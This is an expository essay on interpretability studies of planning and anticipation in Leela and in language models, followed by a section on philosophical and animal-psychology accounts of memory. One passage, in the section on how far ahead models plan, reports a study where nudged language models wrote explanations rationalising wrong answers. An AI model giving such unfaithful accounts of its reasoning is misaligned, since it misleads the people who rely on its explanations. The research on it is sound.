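A network can look ahead successfully and still make the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this by reading off the move that Leela would choose after each layer if the later layers contributed nothing. They identified 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The same selection rules gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved, so forgotten puzzles are not rare. In each forgotten puzzle, Leela also gave every later winning move a probability above 50 percent once the preceding correct moves had been made.

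The earlier layers might have found the winning move by luck or through a simple preference for checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing the connection from the third move to the first reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent.

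They also checked whether that connection had put the winning move on top at the second-to-last layer, using only puzzles in which the move was on top there and patching had shown look-ahead to be present. Removing the connection changed the top move in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. In the others, different connections or simpler rules may have been enough to keep the winning move on top. So there is good evidence that look-ahead operates in forgotten puzzles, but less evidence that it alone was responsible for every correct intermediate choice.

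The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of forgotten puzzles, and Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3 percent. In 63.4 percent of the puzzles, the winning move was still ranked first after the last exchange of information between squares, so only the final processing of each square could have displaced it.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play. They changed the activations after a late layer so that Leela put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, Leela gained 519 solutions and lost 129 on a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles. Random changes to the activations helped much less.

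This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the mistakes. But the same change also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles whose solution had not ranked first at any layer, so it may do more than restore answers that Leela had already found. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, and a network that gives less weight to threats will probably choose more of them. We can't assume that look-ahead produced every recovered move.

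The training objective doesn't explain the dropped moves either. When the researchers ran the kind of search that had produced Leela's training examples, it favoured the winning move in 99.4 percent of forgotten puzzles. Safe play presumably works well in most positions, and Leela plays safe even where its own look-ahead points to a better move. The full engine can recover the winning move with enough outside search.

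Suppose Leela has a mate in two but plays a quiet move instead. Someone watching the game would say that it missed the mate. Yet its activations might represent the mating move, and this representation might make the first move of the line nearly six times as likely as it would otherwise be. If Leela always plays its most probable move, this influence doesn't change what it plays here. If it chooses at random according to the probabilities, the influence makes the winning move more likely but doesn't explain the quiet move.

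Saying that Leela "anticipated the mate" suggests both that it represented the mate and that it acted accordingly. In a forgotten puzzle, it is more accurate to say that Leela represented the mating move but didn't play towards it. The blunder is evidence that Leela doesn't act on its look-ahead in such positions, but weak evidence that it doesn't look ahead at all. A correct move isn't conclusive either, because a preference for checks could have produced it. We would need to show that Leela would have chosen differently without the representation of the rook on h4 before saying that it played the knight to g6 because it anticipated the mate.

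## Anticipation in language models

Researchers can sometimes use a language model's activations for earlier words to predict words it hasn't written yet. The model may have prepared for the later words, or something it computed only for the earlier words may have turned out to be useful again.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) called these possibilities *pre-caching* and *breadcrumbs*. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with its next word but is likely to help with a later one. Breadcrumbs are features that the model needs for its next word and that also help with later ones. For example, a model reading about a hospital might represent the medical setting because this makes "ward" more likely as the next word. The same feature makes "nurse" easier to predict five words later, though the model didn't compute it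 for that purpose.

### Training a model to ignore later words

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its *loss*, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text. To see where pre-caching could come from, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$, and let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$. In a text with $n$ positions, the signal that adjusts the weights is

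$$\nabla \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

Each term measures how a change to the weights at position $i$ would affect the loss at position $j$. The terms with $j = i$ train each position to predict its own next word. The terms with $j > i$ train it to compute something useful for later positions, which is how pre-caching develops. *Myopic training* removes the terms with $j > i$. A model trained this way can still use whatever earlier positions have computed, but it isn't trained to compute anything at those positions for later use.

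Wu and colleagues first showed that a small transformer can learn pre-caching. At each position, their network received a random number $x$ and the result of a biased coin flip. On tails, it had to output $x$. On heads, which came up with probability $p$, it had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ for the previous ten numbers. Two layers can hardly compute ten sines at once, but they can add them if each position has already computed its own. With $p = 0.01$, there is a 90 percent chance that the network will never need a given sine ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), but probes showed that it computed them anyway. The network's error was between 0.003 and 0.096 for different values of $p$, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Myopic networks had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, so they learned very little about the sums.

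The network prepares for a possible later sum without anticipating it. The sine it stores is a property of a number it has already received, and the network needs no state for the sum. Similarly, an animal can store food by instinct without expecting winter.

A model can also anticipate without pre-caching. If it represents "umbrella" to choose "an", that representation helps with its next word, so myopic training would still encourage it and it would count as a breadcrumb. But the model would also be anticipating a word it hadn't written yet. Evidence for breadcrumbs therefore counts against special preparation for later words, but it doesn't rule out this kind of anticipation.

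Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in a small model trained on ordinary language. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, from scratch, and its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that used only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of using earlier tokens.

The gap grew with size in Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and Wu and colleagues do not consider it negligible in the largest. But the Pythia models had already had ordinary training, so the experiment measured what they lost when myopic training changed them. That may differ from what they would have lacked if they had been trained myopically from the start.

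Factors other than size probably matter too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny transformers on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap about six times as large as GPT-2's. Probes for parts of speech worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple grammar apparently didn't require pre-caching.

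Rofin and colleagues also describe *circuit sharing*, another way for a model to acquire features that don't help with its next word. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that it learned for positions where the feature is useful can also appear at positions where it isn't. In a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, they found that both circuit sharing and pre-caching helped produce representations of squares that made no difference to the next move. Circuit sharing probably contributed more. So even a feature that is useful only later may be a side effect of the shared weights.

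### The case for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues then studied Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Retraining a model of this size would have been too expensive, so they removed one feature at a time at a position $i$ and measured how much each later prediction changed. With $d_j$ for the change in the prediction of the token at position $j$, they calculated

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}.$$

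The denominator of $Q$ is the change in the prediction of the next token. A feature with a high $Q$ mostly affects later tokens, which suggests that it developed through pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the model's activations. If pre-caching were responsible for this look-ahead, the map should rely mostly on features with a high $Q$, but it relied on them less than on the others. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

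The evidence is good for what a linear map can read from ordinary text, averaged over many features. It is weaker evidence about anticipation, because a feature that stands for a later word can have a low $Q$. For example, a feature for "umbrella" that favours "an" has a large effect on the next token, so it would have a low $Q$.

Planning may also do little to help a model predict ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes for the eighth token ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In rhyming couplets, probes at the end of the first line predicted the rhyme, about eight tokens later, far more accurately.

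### The carrot and the rabbit

Rhyme is useful for studying anticipation because the requirement that a line end in a rhyme is set before the model starts writing the line. The model could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could choose one beforehand and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues tested which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does, and also traced how the same model does addition.

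The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model could complete it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined its activations with a transcoder that had 30 million features, concentrating on the newline token that ends the first line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at that token, before the model had written any of the second line, even though neither word had appeared in the poem.

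When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", to fit the new ending. When the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" found in another poem, the model ended the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". They tried this change at each token of the prompt in turn, and it affected the last word only at the newline.

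In a separate test on 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. This measures how often the model will write towards a word that researchers supply, not how often it chooses one in advance by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some features, or that the model may not always plan.

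The evidence of anticipation in the carrot poem is strong. The model had a state for a particular word it hadn't yet written, and changing that state changed both the word and the ones leading up to it. But the test at every token used only one poem. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that the original account omits the strength of the interventions and the probabilities without them. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model, because its weights are private.

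### Planning for "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen based a definition of planning on the two effects in the carrot poem. It requires the model to have an internal state that represents a later word. This state must cause the model to write that word, at a position later than the next token (*forward planning*), and to write earlier words that lead up to it (*backward planning*).

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the second condition. A model may already have a state for "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing this state may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so the state probably doesn't cause "is". In that case, the model plans forward but not backward.

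Their simplest test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to take account of the noun when it chooses the article. They tried this on five models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights from Qwen3, a family of open models. The two smallest always chose "a". The larger models did better, but only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it.

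Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to trace how this model chose "an". At the word "is", features for accountants and accounting were active, and these activated features that raised the probability of "an". When the researchers set the features for the planned word to zero in cases the models had got right, the models chose "an" less often. When they multiplied those features by five in cases the models had got wrong, the models chose "an" much more often, whereas multiplying random features didn't help.

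Neither intervention made much difference when the correct article was "a". The model may use "a" by default and need information about the noun mainly to produce the rarer "an".

A less interesting explanation would also fit these results. A transcoder feature affects the original model by adding a list of numbers to its activations. The list for "accountant" might happen to resemble the list that makes "an" more likely. The feature would then raise the probability of "an" directly, and some other mechanism could raise the probability of both articles wherever the sentence needed one.

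To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the planned word again but froze all the other features at their usual values, so the planned word could affect the article only directly. Setting its features to zero did much less harm than before, and multiplying them made the models worse as often as it made them better. So the direct effect can't explain most of the result, and the features in between must matter.

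The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, like the action chunks that psychologists study in habits. Hanna and Ameisen respond with a second task, which begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The correct continuation is "is 1", which a model is much less likely to have stored as a unit. Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out the number but failed to use it to choose the earlier verb, writing things like "there are 1 dog".

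The topic of accounting could still be a learned trigger for "an". Hanna and Ameisen have some evidence against this. When they strengthened the features for planned words, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom wrote "a" or "an" first. It would also help to test prompts that lead a model to write "a chartered accountant". A simple trigger should still favour "an" in these prompts, but the accountant state should not if the model uses it as information about the later word.

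A third task had a less clear result. In Spanish, a model must choose between "el" and "la" according to the gender of the noun that follows. The features Hanna and Ameisen found responded to the noun in English, where it has no gender.

### Couplets in Qwen3

A rhyme is a harder test because the model has to prepare for a word several tokens away. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The model with 14 billion weights found a perfect rhyme for about 60 percent of them. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

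The model seems to have reached "laid" more by improvising than by planning. The rhyme had little effect on how it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect this position activated and made the model attend to the end of the first line. This brought forward features for the sound "-ayed", which eventually led to "laid".

The researchers next weakened the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The 14-billion-parameter model then used the new rhyme in roughly 40 percent of cases, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines the model had written with these changes. If the model had composed those lines to suit the new rhyme, the rhyme should fit them more easily than it fits the original lines. With the sound features still changed, the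 model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after the new lines as after the original ones.

The model showed little sign of having composed the whole line to fit the rhyme, but some sign of planning over a shorter distance. In a few couplets, the larger models had features for a particular coming word, such as "night", before they wrote "in the night". Strengthening such features in unrelated stories sometimes produced whole phrases that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream".

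The result for forward planning in couplets is weaker evidence of anticipation than it may seem. A feature for the sound "-ayed" at the end of the first line might only record how that line ended. Changing the record would change the rhyme that the model looks up later, much as editing the current number changes the later outputs of a model that counts in twos. The features for "rabbit" are different because the first line didn't contain that word. When a feature represents only a sound that the model has already processed, the case for anticipation depends mostly on evidence that the model chose the words in between to lead up to the rhyme.

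### Rhymes in 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report such evidence in all 23 open models they tested, which have 1 to 32 billion weights. They did not need transcoders. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", they averaged the activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token of a new poem.

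In one example, the first line ended in "reddish brick", and without the change Gemma 2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the change, it tended to end the second line with "sun and rain". The change worked in all 23 models when made at the last word of the first line, although the models worst at rhyming used the new rhyme much less often than they normally used the correct one.

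Maar and colleagues tested whether the words in between were leading up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model finish what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. After steering, most models produced the new rhyme at a similar rate. The first line was no longer in the input, so something in the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely.

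This supports backward planning, but perhaps only over a short distance. "Sun and" is enough to suggest "rain", so the model might have written most of the line freely and started to prepare for the rhyme a few tokens before the end. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that read from the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected the model's predictions only near the end of the second line. Copying just these heads' activations from a steered run into an ordinary one reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect in four example couplets.

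Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern for "a" and "an". They asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and steered the models towards the other noun at the question mark. In all 23 models, this shifted the choice of article towards the one that fits the other noun. The result is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that their smallest models always preferred "a", because steering can change how often a model uses "an" even if the model doesn't reliably choose it by itself.

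### Is anything stored at the newline?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for planned words were active at the newline, so several researchers examined the newline in open models. Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme better from the newline than from the first word of the second line.

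They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. For example, they took one first line ending in "fright" and another ending in "fear", copied activations from one run into the other, and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. The table shows the results of patching every layer at once in the largest models.

| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the newline |
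|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other 11 models, patching the newline produced the other rhyme in at most 7 percent of lines. So a probe can find the rhyme at the newline even in models that don't use it there. Gemma-3-27B is the only exception. Around layer 30 of 62, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline, and Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads.

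Even in Gemma-3-27B, the newline may contain only a copy of the sound that ended the first line. Ma and Rui measured how often the rhyme changed. They did not test whether the model had chosen a particular word or written the rest of the line to suit it. They also used only five pairs of poems, so the percentages are rough.

Jacopin tested four smaller models in more detail, the largest being Gemma 2 2B, with 2.6 billion weights. He searched open transcoders for features that favour rhyming words, then suppressed some and injected others, as Lindsey and colleagues had done. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, the change affected the rhyme almost only when he made it at the final token. Making it at the newline had no effect.

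A prompt that stops there leaves the model with nothing to plan, so Jacopin also let the models write the whole line. Injecting "around" at the newline made Gemma 2 2B begin the line with that word in 703 of 720 attempts, but it didn't change the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

Jacopin had looked for features that directly favour a word, and these might have been the wrong kind, so he repeated the test without a transcoder. He took pairs of poems whose text up to the newline differed only in the last word, and copied all the newline's activations from one poem to the other. Gemma 2 2B then used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. This difference could easily be chance, and the test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4 percent.

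The patch did carry some information, since the line opened with the last word of the other poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch. But Gemma 2 2B still had access to the last word of its own third line, and Ma and Rui's results suggest that small models usually get the rhyme from there. Jacopin's test is therefore good evidence that this model stores no rhyme plan at the newline, but weaker evidence that it has none anywhere. He says that he infers improvisation from the absence of a plan.

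*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) is not an independent replication of the result from Claude. It reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had a planning site like Claude's, using "prolepsis" for an early commitment that later layers sustain and never correct. Jacopin published a correction in July. The site was the final token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, where a change affects only the next word and so doesn't show forward planning. The newline had no effect in these models. A related analysis had also read activations from the wrong place in the network, so the rhyme features it reported at the final token were an artefact.

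### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the tests on couplets.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Did the rhyme change? | Did the earlier words lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words at the newline | Yes, 70% of the time in 25 poems | Yes, in the examples |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | Features for sounds at the end of the first line | Often, in the larger models | Little sign over a whole line |
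| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion weights | Average activations at the last word | Yes, in all models | Yes, more than chance |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion weights | All activations at the newline | Clearly only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | All activations at the newline | No clear change | Not measured |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Nearly all these models plan if planning only requires a state at the end of the first line that later determines the rhyme. Fewer do if the model must also write the rest of the second line to suit the rhyme. How far ahead the model prepares also matters, because writing "sun and" to prepare for "rain" is much easier than composing a whole line. Only the experiment on Claude provides good evidence that a model had chosen particular candidate words before it began the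 line. Maar and colleagues' claim that planning in a weak sense begins in models with a billion weights is therefore compatible with Jacopin's claim that the smallest models have no plan at the newline.

The choice of features also affects the result. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing what had led to a particular word, whereas Jacopin looked for features that favour a word directly, which tends to find features that act on the next token. In one of his experiments, injecting one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while injecting a different one raised it 33,860-fold. Even then, the probability was only about 0.9 percent, so a large relative change can leave the text almost unaffected.

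Model size only partly explains the differences between models. Small models rhyme less reliably, and planning seems to become more common as models grow. But patching the newline had no clear effect on Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open model in these studies, while Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme from the newline in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. Gemma models, unlike the Qwen and Llama models, treat a comma and a newline as separate tokens, but this can't be the whole explanation because the smaller Gemma-3 models also do this and don't use the newline. Nobody has yet identified the cause.

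It is also unclear why Maar and colleagues found backward planning in Qwen3 models when Hanna and Ameisen found so little. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the line, which may have hidden any contribution from the line itself. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering, so their test should detect smaller adjustments. Applying both tests to the same lines would help to settle this.

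### How far ahead models plan

Written reasoning might require planning over longer distances. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged language models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations that rationalised those answers. Maar and colleagues argue that such a model must represent the answer before it writes the explanation, and that the answer then shapes the steps leading to it. This would be backward planning over many sentences.

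However, the explanation alone can't show that the model anticipated its final answer. The nudge might have made each step slightly more likely without the model having any internal state that represented that answer. Researchers would need to find such a state before the explanation begins, change that state, and check whether the steps change to support a different answer.

Training may also limit how far ahead models plan. A model learning to predict existing text is always given the correct earlier words. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the text still continues with "an", so the mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from the words it chose.

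Maar and colleagues found that models with additional training to follow instructions usually scored higher on the study's planning measures than versions without it. This is consistent with the suggestion, but these models were also better at rhyming, and their extra training differed from ordinary prediction in other ways. A more direct test would train one copy of a model with reinforcement learning on its own poems and another copy with more ordinary prediction, then compare how early in the line each begins to prepare for the rhyme.

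## What memory is and which behaviour shows it

When the largest Qwen3 model ended a line with "laid" to rhyme with "stayed", it used activations left over from a line it had already read. It is natural to say that the model remembered how the first line ended, but "remember" covers several related abilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory points out. Evidence for one of them may not be evidence for another. The broadest definition, which appears in the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*, is the storage and retrieval of information. It covers both brains and computers, so it doesn't help much here.

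Suppose a woman trips over an unlit step in a friend's hall. Four things could later help her avoid it. She may have got used to lifting her foot there without thinking, which is a *lasting change in disposition*. She may glance at the step, pick up a tray that hides it and keep its position in mind for a few seconds, which is a *state held over a delay*. She may know that there is a step in the hall, which is a *stored fact* that she could have learned from her friend's warning without ever tripping. Or she may remember tripping last Tuesday, which is *recall of a particular event*.

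Habits and cached values are lasting changes in disposition caused by past events, but they usually carry little information about any one event. For example, suppose an action's stored value starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. Rewards of 4 and then 8 raise the value to 2 and then 5, while rewards of 8 and then 6 raise it to 4 and then 5. Both histories end at 5, so nobody could tell from the stored value which one took place.

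### What recalling an event requires

In 1966, the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed an influential account of remembering with three conditions, which Sutton and Windhorst (2009) quote in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*. The person must now represent the past thing within certain limits of accuracy. The person must have observed it or, if it was something private like an itch, must have had it. The past experience must have helped produce a state, or a series of states, that helped produce the present representation.

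Michaelian and Robins (2018) explain the causal condition in *Beyond the Causal Theory?* with the example of Roger, who sees a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. If he then invents a story that happens to match the show exactly, he is imagining it. Suppose instead that he described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and Lane repeats the description to him afterwards. Roger's experience is a cause of what he now says, but he has relearned the story. Martin and Deutscher therefore require a memory trace, a lasting state that the experience left in him and that helps cause his description of the show. Roger can be prompted and still remember, as when Lane's mention of the rabbit brings back the rest of the evening.

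Martin and Deutscher also described a painter who paints a scene from his own past while believing he has made it up. On their account, he is remembering. Some philosophers disagree because he isn't disposed to treat the scene as evidence about his past. If Martin and Deutscher are right, a trained system can remember an event without representing it as past.

Sutton and Windhorst raise a harder case, in which a witness sees a crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. After a friend says the car was green, the witness remembers it as green. The memory is now more accurate, but the detail about colour comes from the friend. The case seems less difficult if we judge the details separately and say that the witness remembers the crash but learned the colour from the friend.

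The psychologist Endel Tulving's notion of *episodic memory* is more demanding. As Pendleton and Clayton (2026) explain in *Time in mind*, it involves a sense of reliving the event and an awareness that the person remembering it is the same person who lived through it. Someone can know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering the lesson where they learned it. Behaviour can't easily reveal a sense of reliving, so below, *recall* means only the present use of a memory trace of a particular earlier event or state because of the information it carries.

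### Bent metal, a thermostat and a slime mould

A bent spoon contains a memory trace in the sense that the bend is a lasting effect of an earlier event, and a detective could work out from it which way somebody pushed. But the spoon doesn't recall anything, because only the detective uses the information.

A thermostat with a lag comes closer to having memory. Suppose it turns the boiler on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, the boiler will be on if the room reached 19 more recently than 21, and off otherwise. The switch stays in position after the temperature changes, and its position affects what the thermostat does. However, the position is the same whether the room was at 19 degrees ten minutes ago or ten hours ago, and its only use is to control the boiler. The rule "the boiler stays on until the room reaches 21, then off until it falls to 19" predicts everything the thermostat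 will do, so describing this as recall adds nothing.

The slime mould *Physarum* spreads over surfaces as a network of tubes. It leaves a trail of slime and tends to avoid places where it finds one, which keeps it from searching the same ground twice. Its body also carries traces, because tubes near food grow thicker. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes this thickening as a physical memory of where the food was.

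The slime trail is a lasting effect of the mould's earlier visit, carries information about that visit and affects where the mould goes next, but it lies outside the mould. Martin and Deutscher considered a rule that the chain of causes must stay inside the body, and rejected it because of two imaginary cases. In one, a student who can't remember chemical formulae burns them into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the exam. The chain never leaves his body, but he doesn't remember what he read in the book. In the other, creatures receive metal boxes at birth. While connected to the boxes, they remember just as we do, without ever consulting them, but when separated from them they can remember nothing.

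The student can give back only what the marks supply, while the creatures can search their memories as people do. By this test, the mould resembles the student, because it detects a mark and gets no information about its earlier visit beyond what the mark provides. If an experimenter coated the whole surface with slime, the mould would lose this guidance even though nothing inside it had changed. The mould itself needs only to respond to a present stimulus, but together with its trail it keeps a record of where it has been. Anyone who says that a system remembers should therefore specify whether the system includes its surroundings.

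### Measuring memory in the surroundings

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) describe such records mathematically. They call an observation $o$ an *artifact* if seeing it guarantees that the agent made some different observation $o'$ earlier. For example, if a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place, seeing the folded page guarantees that she saw it unfolded earlier.

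They prove that someone can always shorten a history $H$ that contains an artifact by at least one observation, giving a history $H'$ with

$$I(O_{t+1};H) = I(O_{t+1};H').$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation. The shorter history predicts the next observation just as well because the artifact implies the omitted observation.

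Martin and colleagues then trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. The agents learned cached values and acted only on what they currently saw, so they carried nothing over from one step to the next. An agent with 16 weights per action and the shortest path visible collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path. Martin and colleagues call this *externalised memory*, because the agent needed less internal capacity to do as well.

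A path drawn by an experimenter doesn't record anything the agent has done. Random paths and geometric landmarks also reduced the capacity some agents needed, so the measure detects useful surroundings in general. In the experiment closest to the slime mould case, the agent's own movements left a trail that gradually faded. The trail clearly reduced the capacity needed at only one of the five agent sizes tested. This is some evidence that an agent can benefit from its own tracks without being trained specifically to do so. It doesn't show that the agent recalls its visits, because the agent may treat the trail like any other visual cue. An experimenter could test for an additional, internal trace by erasing the trail and checking whether the agent still avoids the places it has visited.

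### What rats learn without a reward

Experiments on *latent learning* separate stored facts from rewarded habits. In 1929, the psychologist Hugh Blodgett let hungry rats run through a maze once a day. Some found food at the end from the first day, while others found none for several days. The day after the second group first found food, they made far fewer errors. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik did a similar experiment in 1930, using a maze with 14 choice points. Rats that first found food on the eleventh day did about as well on the twelfth as rats that had been finding it all along.

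A simple cached-value learner could not improve so quickly. Value spreads back from the food by only one turn per run, so the first of 14 turns would gain no value until the fourteenth meal. A learner that instead credited every turn on the way to its first meal would credit its wrong turns too.

A better defence of habit is that leaving the maze may have been a small reward in itself. The unfed rats may therefore already have had weak preferences for the right turns, and food may have made them act on those preferences more decisively. Lind's formula for choosing between actions shows how this could work. If the right turn has a value of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.1, the rat turns the right way about 55 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 98 percent of the time with $\beta = 20$, although it has learned nothing new about the maze.

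Moving the food would help to decide between these explanations. Suppose a rat explores the maze without food, and the experimenter then carries it to the end of a blind alley and feeds it there. A rat with strengthened habits should run to the exit as before, while one that has learned the layout should run to the blind alley. A learner with a successor representation could also run to the blind alley, so this result wouldn't prove that the rat looks ahead.

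Even a rat that passes a maze test might not remember any particular run. It could know the layout the way people know their way around town without remembering when they first walked down each street.

### Worms, peanuts and time

An animal's behaviour is evidence of recall only if it depends on a particular event. Western scrub jays hide food and return for it later, and in 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this habit to test the birds' memory. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) describe the design in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*. A jay hid either peanuts or waxworms in one tray, then hid the other food in a second tray 120 hours later. After another 4 hours it could search both trays, so the first food had been hidden for 124 hours and the second for 4.

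Jays prefer worms to peanuts. In training, one group found that worms were still fresh after 4 hours but had rotted after 124. For another group, the experimenters replaced the old worms with fresh ones, so these birds never learned that worms decay. Before the test, the experimenters removed all the food so the birds couldn't find it by smell. The table shows where the birds mainly searched.

| Experience in training | Worms hidden 4 hours ago | Worms hidden 124 hours ago |
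|---|---|---|
| Old worms had decayed | Worm tray | Peanut tray |
| Experimenters had replaced old worms | Worm tray | Worm tray |

The second group of jays, whose worms had been replaced, still searched for them after 124 hours, so forgetting where the worms were can't alone explain why the first group switched to peanuts. In a later study, jays also learned to return for foods that ripened with time, which is hard to explain if memory only fades.

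The jays might have used familiarity instead of time. A tray they had last seen 124 hours ago should look less familiar than one from that morning, so they could have avoided worms in trays that looked unfamiliar. According to Worsfold and colleagues, later experiments by Clayton and Dickinson ruled out this simpler explanation. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the bird the old tray again shortly before the test, without letting it hide anything, which would make the tray more familiar without making the worms fresher.

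Clayton and Dickinson called the ability *episodic-like memory* because the birds combined information about what they had hidden, where, and how long ago, but the experiment couldn't show whether they relived the event.

### A model of a food-hiding bird

Those who follow Morgan's Canon will want to know whether something simpler could produce this behaviour. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, built the two models that Voudouris, Cheke and Halina compared. Their main model does more than link cues with hunger, because it also stores information about each cache. It works as follows:

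1. The simulated bird attends to a random object, such as a worm or a tray. It acts on the object if its preference for doing so is above a random threshold, and otherwise attends to something else.
2. It has a separate hunger level for each kind of food, which falls when it eats that food. Hunger affects whether it eats, hides or searches for food.
3. When it hides a cricket in a tray, connections grow between the neurons for that tray and a neuron for crickets.
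4. Over the following nights, these connections move to cricket neurons in later layers. Seeing the tray three days later activates the cricket neuron in the fourth layer. The active neuron therefore indicates both the food and its age.
5. If the bird digs up a rotten cricket, the link between the active neuron and searching becomes weaker. The bird then searches less wherever it has a cricket of the same age.
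6. Searching a tray also reactivates the neurons that led the bird to hide food there. If it finds good food, it becomes more likely to use that tray again, and if the food has gone or is rotten, less likely.

An experiment from 2003 shows why the third to fifth steps matter. Jays hid peanuts and crickets in a different tray on each of three days. On days four and five, they opened the first two trays and found that three-day-old crickets had rotted, although such crickets had been fresh in the past. On day six, they searched the third tray less for crickets than for peanuts. They had hidden those crickets before learning the bad news, so a value stored at that time could not have taken account of it. (A bird that had gone off all crickets would do the same. The model predicts that it should still search for younger ones.)

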